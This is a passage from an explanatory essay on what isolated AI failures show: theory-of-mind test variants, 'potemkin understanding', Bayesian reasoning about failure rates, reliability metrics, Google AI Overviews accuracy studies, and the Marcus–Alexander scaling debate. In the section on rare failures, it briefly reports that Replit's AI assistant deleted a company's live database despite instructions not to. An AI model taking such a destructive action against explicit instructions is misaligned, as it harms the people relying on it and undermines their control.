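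The first premise is therefore false as a strict universal claim. A weaker version may be true, in which a system with the ability will pass a trivial variant far more often than one without it. Then a failure is evidence that the ability is missing, but not proof, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often people who have the ability fail the same variant. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models did significantly worse than the human participants on the altered stories.

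### Were the alterations trivial?

Ullman called his alterations trivial in 2023, but Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, were less sure two years later. They note that the story with the transparent bag requires some physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs, because the reader has to combine what Sam thinks with how transparent plastic works. They would hesitate to attribute a failure to a missing theory of mind if the model simply didn't know what "transparent" meant.

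The wording may also mislead. Children watching a scene acted out with puppets see many details that don't matter, but readers of a written story expect every sentence to be there for a reason, so a sentence about a label suggests that the label matters. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive full of audio files has a label that "confusingly" reads "video files". Hu and colleagues suggest that this word leads readers to expect a confused character, although the character's boss has told her to ignore the label.

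Some of Ullman's own stories have the same problem. In the story where Mark phones John about the cat, Ullman kept the original closing sentence, which says that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. A careful reader could take this to mean that John is unsure whether Mark really moved the cat. The closing sentence is a weaker explanation for GPT-3.5's error on the story with transparent containers, because GPT-3.5 still got that story wrong when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room.

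### Taking the transparent bag apart

The best way to find out what an alteration requires is to remove the requirements one at a time. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) did this for stories with transparent containers in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

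The researchers thought that models might not be inferring that people can see into a transparent container, that someone who reads its label also looks at it, or that someone who looks at the contents recognises them. For each possibility, the researchers added a few words that made the inference unnecessary. They ran each version of 14 stories 20 times on each model, which gave 280 answers per version from each.

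| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent", with nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

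With nothing added, both models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, so they usually chose the label rather than answering at random.

Explaining transparency made no difference, which weakens the explanation that a model trained only on text fails because it has never seen a transparent bag. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4, at least, improved much more when the story stated that she recognised what was inside.

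Pi and colleagues then checked whether something else about the added sentence could explain GPT-4's improvement. The sentence put more text between the label and the question, so they tried a version in which Anna recognised what the label said. GPT-4 got 27% right. The sentence also mentioned Anna's mind, so they tried a version in which she "visualizes" the contents, and GPT-4 got 56% right. Both changes helped a little, but neither came close to 90%. (OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 by then, so they couldn't repeat these checks with it.)

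The result partly supports both sides. If GPT-4 had merely been matching the story to others it had seen, the extra sentence shouldn't have helped so much, because it didn't make the story any more like the familiar ones. But a model with a robust theory of mind wouldn't have needed to be told that people recognise what they look at. Pi and colleagues say this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

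A defender of GPT-4 could argue that the missing inference is an auxiliary factor, not part of theory of mind. This is more plausible if GPT-4 didn't know what "transparent" means than if it didn't know that people learn things by seeing them. Young children understand that a person who can see into a container will know what it holds. The extra sentence also nearly gives away the answer, since it almost states that Anna knows the container holds ice cream. GPT-4 still had to work out from this what she loved eating, which shows that it had part of the ability. The original failures were good evidence that it lacked another part.

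So the failures on the transparent bag did show that GPT-4 was missing something, but identifying it took a series of controlled comparisons. Someone who saw only the first wrong answer might have concluded that GPT-4 knew nothing about beliefs, or that it didn't know what "transparent" meant, and either conclusion would probably have been wrong.

### Have newer models learned, or seen the test?

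Models from 2025 do much better on some false-belief tests, but not on all. In a test described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where a character falsely believed an object to be, at every level of reasoning effort. The older GPT-4o gave the right container only 43% in one condition. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used tasks that required planning and action. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21 points lower.

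Neither of these tests used Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) did test models on modified tasks, giving each model 14 scores, and the results were uneven. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, received full marks on eight, half marks on three and zero on three. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also received full marks on eight, but zero on four. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may understate what the best systems can do now.

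Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because Ullman's stories have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues describe a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time it fails, somebody adds the missing product. The machine fails less often but never learns a method of multiplying. They worry that companies improve their chatbots in a similar way, by training them on published failures, a practice they call "training away". Ullman foresaw the problem and, in a footnote, apologised to future researchers for publishing his stories.

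*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a story is "a classic example of a false belief test", which is some evidence that they recognise the genre. A psychology student would recognise the test too, so this isn't cheating. But a model that recognises the usual plot is the most likely to fail when the plot is altered, so testers need new alterations as well as new stories.

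### Why a few questions are enough for people

Kosinski had argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind, or the tests don't measure theory of mind in children either. Ullman disagreed, arguing that a test can be valid for people but not for machines. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches the dot when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't make the test useless for children.

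In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formal account of exams. An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of the usual 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single question about the middle line would reveal the misunderstanding.

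In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept marks every possible example or description of it as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. But this guarantee covers only the ways people interpret the concept (F_h). A model might misunderstand it in a way that no person would, and so answer every keystone question correctly but still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce rhyming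 words when it had to use the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

This account explains why a single failure can weigh more against a model than against a person. If a student defines a haiku perfectly but then writes a bad one, her teacher reasonably assumes that she was careless, based on experience of how people misunderstand things. Nobody has comparable experience with models, so a model's correct definition gives less reason to treat its bad haiku as a slip.

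### How common are potemkins?

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it use the concept in three tasks: deciding whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

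The models made errors in 40% of cases both when producing examples and when editing. Their error rate for classification was about 28%, which the researchers reported as 55% because they doubled it so that 100% would correspond to guessing.

They also asked models to judge their own examples. A model would produce a slant rhyme, for example, and then decide in a separate query whether that was a slant rhyme. If it answered no, it had been wrong at least once, whatever the right answer was. GPT-4o contradicted itself this way about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, less than 2% of the time.

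The most serious criticism is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the failures don't show a specifically inhuman kind of misunderstanding. The post also complains that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it mistakenly halves all three error rates when the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. Its writer still accepts the study as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors.

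Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They found that requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, improved its later answers only modestly. They also gave examples of errors they thought no person who understood the concept would make. This judgement is reasonable for the rhyme scheme, but researchers made similar judgements about Ullman's stories before anyone tested them on people.

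The definition also makes no allowance for slips. It counts a model as having potemkin understanding if its interpretation differs from the correct one anywhere, so one wrong answer is enough. By this standard, a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a line would not understand haiku. The experiment is more convincing, because it found errors in a large share of cases across all seven models. Those rates, unlike any single error, suggest that being able to define a concept was a poor guide to whether the models of that time could use it.

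### Two rules that seem to conflict

Shapira and colleagues held that failing one task shows the absence of a general ability. Gwern's slogan is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. These positions are about different claims, so they don't conflict.

Shapira and colleagues count a model as having a general theory of mind only if it handles beliefs correctly across all the ordinary variations of a situation, so one failure on such a variation shows that the model lacks it. Gwern asked whether *any* prompt brings out the ability. One failed prompt can't rule this out, because another might work.

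In the transparent container test, GPT-4 usually failed when the story said only that Anna read the label, so it didn't have a robust general ability. It succeeded 90% of the time when the story also said that she looked and recognised the contents, so it could do some reasoning about other minds under some conditions. It would be a mistake to infer from the failures that GPT-4 can't reason about beliefs at all, or from the successes that it will know what a customer is thinking.

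Shapira and colleagues' rule is too strict if "general" means without exception, because then people don't have a general theory of mind either. The rule is more reasonable if practically everyone with the ability passes the task and the model consistently fails it.

How strict to be also depends on why someone is testing the model. Hu and colleagues accept that developers may want to hold a model to the strictest standard before using it where a misjudgement could cause emotional or physical harm. Such a developer has good reason to reject a model that misreads a transparent bag, whatever the cause. A scientist who wants to know what the model has learned needs to find the cause before concluding that the ability is missing.

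## What does one failure say about how often a model fails?

A company choosing a model may care more about how often it will fail than about why it failed once. One failure is evidence about that rate, but how strong the evidence is depends on what the company already knew about the model and how the company learned of the failure.

### Updating on one failure

Suppose a tester picks one task at random from those the company cares about, and the model fails it. She is considering two possibilities: the model is good and fails 1% of such tasks, or it is poor and fails 20%. A poor model was 20 times as likely to fail this task as a good one, and statisticians call that number the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, she should multiply her earlier odds by it:

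odds after the failure = odds before the failure × likelihood ratio

If she had no idea which kind of model she was testing, her odds that it was poor were 1 to 1. They are now 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Now suppose she had already run 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and seen 10 failures. A good model would fail about 10 of them and a poor one about 200, so her record favours the good model by about 4 × 10^78 to 1. One more failure divides those odds by 20, which makes no practical difference. Her estimate of the failure rate rises only from 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) to 11 in 1,001 (1.1%).

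The odds are so large only because she considered just two failure rates. She couldn't rule out a rate of 1.5% from her record, for example. But with any reasonable set of possible rates, one more result adds little to the thousand she already has. So a newcomer and a heavy user can reasonably react very differently to the same failure.

### A thousand errors a day

The calculation assumes that the tester picked the task at random, but people don't pick viral failures that way. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and gets one in a million wrong, which is about 1,000 errors a day. If one error in a thousand is funny enough to share, users will see about one of those a day, and the chance of a week without any is below 0.1%.

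A much worse chatbot, which makes an error once in a hundred answers, would produce about 10,000 shareable errors a day. With either chatbot, somebody will almost certainly post a ridiculous answer this week. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and seeing such a post should barely change the odds. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs because people see cases that others chose for being striking instead of a random sample.

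Some people also try to get ridiculous answers. Sarkar argues that those who ask a chatbot how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something to share. He adds that a wrong answer can become a common joke only if other people also get it when they ask. Viral errors therefore tend to be repeatable, so repeated wrong answers to a famous question are little evidence of how a chatbot will answer other questions.

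A failure found by chance or by searching can still be informative if few people were looking. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 20 ordinary questions on her first day and gets a wrong answer. The chance of that is about 20 in a million if the chatbot errs once in a million answers, and about 18% if it errs once in a hundred, so what she saw is about 9,000 times as likely at the higher error rate. A stranger who sees her screenshot because it went viral learns almost nothing about the rate, because millions of other users could have posted a similar failure.

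It also matters whether the question was ordinary. An error on a strange question may have taken hundreds of attempts to find, whereas an error on a common question probably took few and will affect many other people who ask the same thing.

Lastly, anyone can check whether the error recurs by asking the question again. If a model had only a 10% chance of getting a question wrong, it would fail all five times in one out of 100,000 sets of five attempts, on average. Five failures out of five therefore show that the model is bad at that question. A tester has to ask the model similar questions to find out whether it is bad at those too.

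### One success in ten, or eight in a row

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (0.9⁸). A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the relevant measure for someone who can recognise a right answer and discard the wrong ones, as with a proof that a computer can check. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, matters more for a chatbot that handles refunds, because every customer gets one answer. The GDELT Project recommends a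 version of pass^5 for benchmarks, in which a model fails a question if any of five runs is wrong. A model with a 90% success rate on every question would then score about 59%.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, and an average over many tasks can hide whether a model fails occasionally on every task or always on a few. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 90% on average, but the first has a 43% chance of solving a given task eight times in a row, while the second will do so for 90% of the tasks. Retrying a failed task will probably work with the first model but never with the second.

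Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by running each task five times. They estimated a success rate p for each task and averaged (2p − 1)² across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if three times out of five.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer-service tasks. They turned off random sampling where the models allowed it, but the agents' results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computation. Agents that could solve a task often didn't do so consistently. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers also calculated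 an overall score that combined consistency with how well agents coped with faults and reworded instructions, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. This score improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose considerably.

The study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, so other agents might be more reliable. The study also gives a reason to check a failure before counting it. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the customer-service benchmark's 50 original airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 tasks out of their main results, and the models' accuracy was considerably higher without them.

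Results from METR show the same gap between what a model can do sometimes and what it can do usually. METR is a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, then METR's highest result. At an 80% success rate, the figure was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

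A failure on a five-hour task gave almost no new information about Opus 4.5, because METR expected it to fail half the time. A failure on a two-minute task would have been more surprising. The five-hour estimate was also uncertain, with an upper limit of over 20 hours, because METR had very few long tasks. METR (2026) later expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the range for recent models.

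### What a clean record can show

Even if a tester sees no failures, the model's failure rate may not be zero. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate p could be before such a clean record became unlikely. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

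n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day could make three million errors a day. Showing that it makes an error less than once in a million answers would take about three million tests without a failure. If the model had failed one of the 1,000 tasks, the limit would have been about 0.47%, so a single failure in a large random sample raises it only modestly.

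The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, where the exact formula works better. By that formula, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The rule also applies only to the kinds of task in the sample, so a thousand correct answers about geography put no limit on how often a model gets drug doses wrong.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Researchers can use a family puzzle to measure how often a model fails instead of relying on an anecdote. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If a leading model answered six, a screenshot might spread widely, but nobody could tell from it how often the model made this mistake.

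In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters in the puzzle to make four variants that should be equally hard. They tested each model on each variant at least 30 times with each type of prompt. One type asked for only the answer, and another encouraged careful thought.

GPT-4 was right about 48% of the time on average, but in 60 attempts at each variant, it was almost never right on one and almost always right on another. Sixty attempts at a single variant could therefore have made it look much worse or much better than its average. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models scored below 40% and some were never right.

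The researchers also tested whether the models were failing at something simpler, such as reading the numbers or adding. They kept the sentence about Alice but asked how many brothers her sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models that had almost always failed the puzzle did well on these questions, and the large differences between variants mostly disappeared.

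*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier version of the study, described a "dramatic breakdown" of basic reasoning in all the leading models. The more careful 2026 version accepts that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned correctly, and calls their ability fragile. That description fits the results better, since a model that is right on almost every attempt at one variant can evidently solve the puzzle in that form. Nezhurina and colleagues also concede that their variants weren't very diverse.

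Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and got nearly every variant right. It did much worse on a new version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle was in its training data. To see whether that could explain the pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle. The model's score rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most of the original variants, but it still did badly on the version with Alice and Bob. Training on the puzzle can produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did so for Claude.

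Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, although it had solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on three newer versions, and their scores varied little between variants. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

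### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model and placed above the search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of one overview that recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza and another that recommended eating a small rock every day.

Google responded in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the glue came from a joke on a discussion forum and the rocks from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the overview had little serious material to use. Google also said that many screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

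Google was right that odd answers were bound to appear among billions of searches, and that people had gone looking for them. But it also reported finding violations of its content policy on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview, a figure that was easy to misread.

The figure measured policy violations, not errors. Google counted overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so an overview that gave the wrong year for a museum's opening wouldn't normally count. The figure also depended on how many violations Google managed to find, and it counted each distinct query once, however many people typed it. Google said only that the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, the passages it copies from web pages and displays above the results. It didn't say how accurate the snippets were.

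*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features on 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, they gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases. That doesn't show which was wrong, but similar overall accuracy would be little comfort to a parent who saw them disagree. Only 11% of the overviews included any medical safeguard.

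The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI overviews. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches using factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

Google objected that the questions came from a benchmark that contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on that benchmark and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. This answers the first objection but not the second. Oumi calls the questions challenging, so overviews may be more accurate on ordinary searches. An AI model marked the answers, and Oumi checked only a small sample by hand. The Decoder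 points out that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

The Times calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for only 13.7% of them. If that share applied to all searches, there would still be about seven million wrong answers an hour.

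Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 separate claims against the pages that the overviews cited and found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11.0% isn't an error rate either.

Health questions produced worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. The questions had a median of 31 words, much longer than most searches. GPT-4.1 did the grading, though in a sample it agreed with doctors slightly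 more than the doctors agreed with each other.

| Source | What it examined | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | Unique queries with an overview | A violation of content policy | Under 1 in 7 million |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Difficult factual questions | A wrong answer | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Claims in overviews on trending searches | No support in the cited pages | 11% |
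| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions with a listed claim to avoid | The overview made the claim | 22% |

The glue answer would have been unsurprising at any of these rates, so nobody could have used it to work out which was closest to the truth. It was more useful as a clue to what caused the error. Google responded to the screenshots by limiting satire and forum posts in its overviews, which it could do without knowing the failure rate.

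### When a rare failure should decide

A rare failure can be a good reason to stop using a system if the failure is expensive enough. Replit's AI assistant, for example, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Suppose an agent saves a firm $2 per task, or $20,000 over its first 10,000 tasks, but deletes a database once in that time, at a cost of $1 million.

One failure gives only a rough idea of the rate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one database deletion in 400,000 tasks to one in 1,800. Even at the lowest rate, deletions would cost the firm about $2.50 per task, which is more than the agent saves. The firm should therefore stop using the agent in this way, even though it doesn't know how often the agent deletes databases. It might keep the agent if it can remove the agent's permission to delete anything, or have a person approve each deletion.

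Acting on weak evidence can also be reasonable when it takes little effort. A participant in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* skipped the overviews because she remembered the advice about rocks. That one answer was poor evidence of how accurate the overviews are in general, but scrolling past an overview takes only a second.

An average score can hide a rare catastrophe, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate reason for concern. They calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A severe violation has a weight of 1 and a minor one 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits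 a minor one in 4% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. But a single catastrophic error in the first million hours would be strong evidence that the system was less safe than its makers had claimed, because a system that met the target would have only about a one in a thousand chance of such an error in that time.

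## What does a failure today show about later models?

A failure rate describes the model that was tested. Critics often conclude from a failure that no later model built the same way will succeed, which is a strict universal claim about systems that mostly don't exist yet. To justify it, they need a reason to think that the approach caused the failure, rather than the model's size, training or settings.

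In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this step in four posts.

### Two trophies plus one

The argument began with an older article. Gary Marcus (2020), in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, had typed the beginnings of short texts and let GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, continue them. When the text put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and it had a person who grew up in Hamburg speak fluent English. His argument ran roughly as follows:

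1. GPT-2 couldn't follow simple events, although it had learned from 40 gigabytes of text.
2. If learning from text were enough for understanding, a system with so much text should have done better.
3. So it is time to consider investing in different approaches.

Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the same prompts to a newer and larger version of GPT-3. It answered between five and seven of nine correctly, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, from a list by Marcus and Ernest Davis, and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In one prompt, a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to check the taste.

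Alexander's own argument was an induction from this record:

1. Marcus published lists of things that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 couldn't do.
2. Within a year or two, a larger model of the same kind could do most of the things on each list.
3. So the next model will probably fix most of the current one's silly mistakes too.

He added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong. The 1966 chatbot ELIZA matched keywords and would return a "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation as if the user had just arrived. An ELIZA 2.0 might stop doing that and still have nothing like human intelligence.

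### Did the model fix the problem or the examples?

Marcus accepted most of the scores but not the conclusion. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he replied that a right answer to an old prompt shows only that the model can now handle that prompt. He and Davis could still easily find new errors of the same kinds, such as errors about physical objects or people's behaviour. For example, Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered that this would take nine months. Marcus argued that the systems therefore still had no internal model of how the world works.

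Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new model had got worse at others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 prompts right, and it gets about 50 wrong. If somebody reruns those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right, so about half of its errors will seem to have been fixed even though the model hasn't changed.

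Luck could explain more of the improvement on one of Alexander's lists than on the other. GPT-2 had scored about 21% on a small benchmark of Marcus's, so rerunning it on nine failures might have produced two right answers by luck, well short of the five to seven the newer model got. But Marcus and Davis had counted 71 successes among their 157 tests of GPT-3. At that rate, the old GPT-3 might have got two or three of the six right on a second try, and the newer version's 4.5 isn't clearly better. When Davis ran the whole set on the newer version, he found fewer wildly wrong answers and some old errors corrected, but some answers had got worse.

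Marcus also suspected that OpenAI might have added his examples to the training data. Alexander had tried to check for this by testing a similar example of his own alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of it. This was a sensible control, but it used only one hand-picked variant per prompt.

Fresh prompts would separate the two explanations better. A researcher would write them before seeing any model's answers and give them to several generations of models. If models were only absorbing published examples, they would improve more on the old prompts than on the fresh ones. If they were getting better at the underlying tasks, they would improve on both.

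Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. The bet would have revealed little about how often GPT-4 fails, since two people can find plenty of failures in a day whether a model fails on half of their prompts or on one in fifty.

### What would people have answered?

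Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, wondered whether some of Marcus's examples were mistakes at all. Surge AI gave each of five prompts to 15 of its workers.

One prompt from the GPT-3 list describes a lawyer due in court whose suit trousers are stained, but who has a clean and very stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had him wear it to court, which Marcus called a failure of social reasoning. By Surge AI's count, six of the 15 people also had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, although one of them had him postpone the hearing and go to the beach. Three prompts from the GPT-2 list said that someone grew up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton and left the language they speak fluently to be filled in. A third of the answers named a language other than the obvious one, including Dothraki, from *Game of Thrones*. In the last prompt, someone leaves keys in a pub and goes home, and half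 of the people wrote that the keys were now somewhere other than the pub.

Surge AI's test was informal, and the company sells this kind of evaluation. It published only five answers for each of the language prompts and ten for the one about keys. Many of the workers were plainly joking, whereas GPT-3 may not have known that wearing a bathing suit to court is funny. The original examples are hard to interpret for the same reason. A prompt that asks for a continuation has no single right answer, so a strange continuation is poor evidence of missing knowledge. This doesn't excuse the answer about the trophies, since nobody who understood the sentence would count five.

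Alexander also gave the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but the result casts doubt on a premise Marcus's argument needs, that anyone with a model of the world would avoid such errors. Either this child had no model of the world or the premise is too strong. Adults also made errors when researchers gave them the altered theory-of-mind stories. Marcus answered that AI shouldn't aim to copy human weaknesses. People are bad at arithmetic, and nobody would call a machine intelligent because it made arithmetic errors too.

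### Sixty per cent against ninety

Alexander's second post also questioned the inference from small models to large ones. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He guessed 100 trillion for the human brain, which he called the irresponsible answer to a question nobody can answer properly. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, and by his guess both were far smaller than a brain, so he thought it odd to conclude that no model of the kind could ever match a brain.

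A small model would probably make silly mistakes whether or not a much larger one could learn to reason. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the mistakes are weak evidence either way. They would be stronger evidence if the model had already reached the size at which supporters of scaling expected success.

Marcus thought the models were already large enough for their failures to matter. Few projects in history had received a larger budget, he argued, so the scaling hypothesis had already had a good test. He had only called the failures "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives, and in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he complained that Alexander had described him as claiming proof. (Alexander's post now describes Marcus as saying that the failures "provide evidence".)

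Both men then gave probabilities, which were closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander's figures implied a 60% chance that human-level AI would need another paradigm shift, and Marcus said 90%. Alexander's figures also implied a 34% chance that it would need symbol manipulation, in which a program works step by step with explicit rules and stored facts, and Marcus said 80%. So both thought that larger versions of the same models would probably not be enough for human-level AI.

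Without dates and definitions, neither position was easy to refute. No number of failures could refute "Some larger model will manage it", because a supporter could always wait for the next model. One success would refute "No model of this kind will manage it", but only if people agreed on which models were of this kind. Marcus acknowledged this problem, writing that if the first human-level AI were half language model and half symbolic program, supporters of each approach could claim it as theirs.

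The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He added that even if it did, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

### A hundred dollars on a llama

Alexander made one bet with a date, about image generators. In 2022 these were bad at compositionality, which means building a whole correctly from its parts. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. Alexander expected later models to solve this within months. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, because it required a model of the world.

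They staked $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, shown in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven perched on her shoulder
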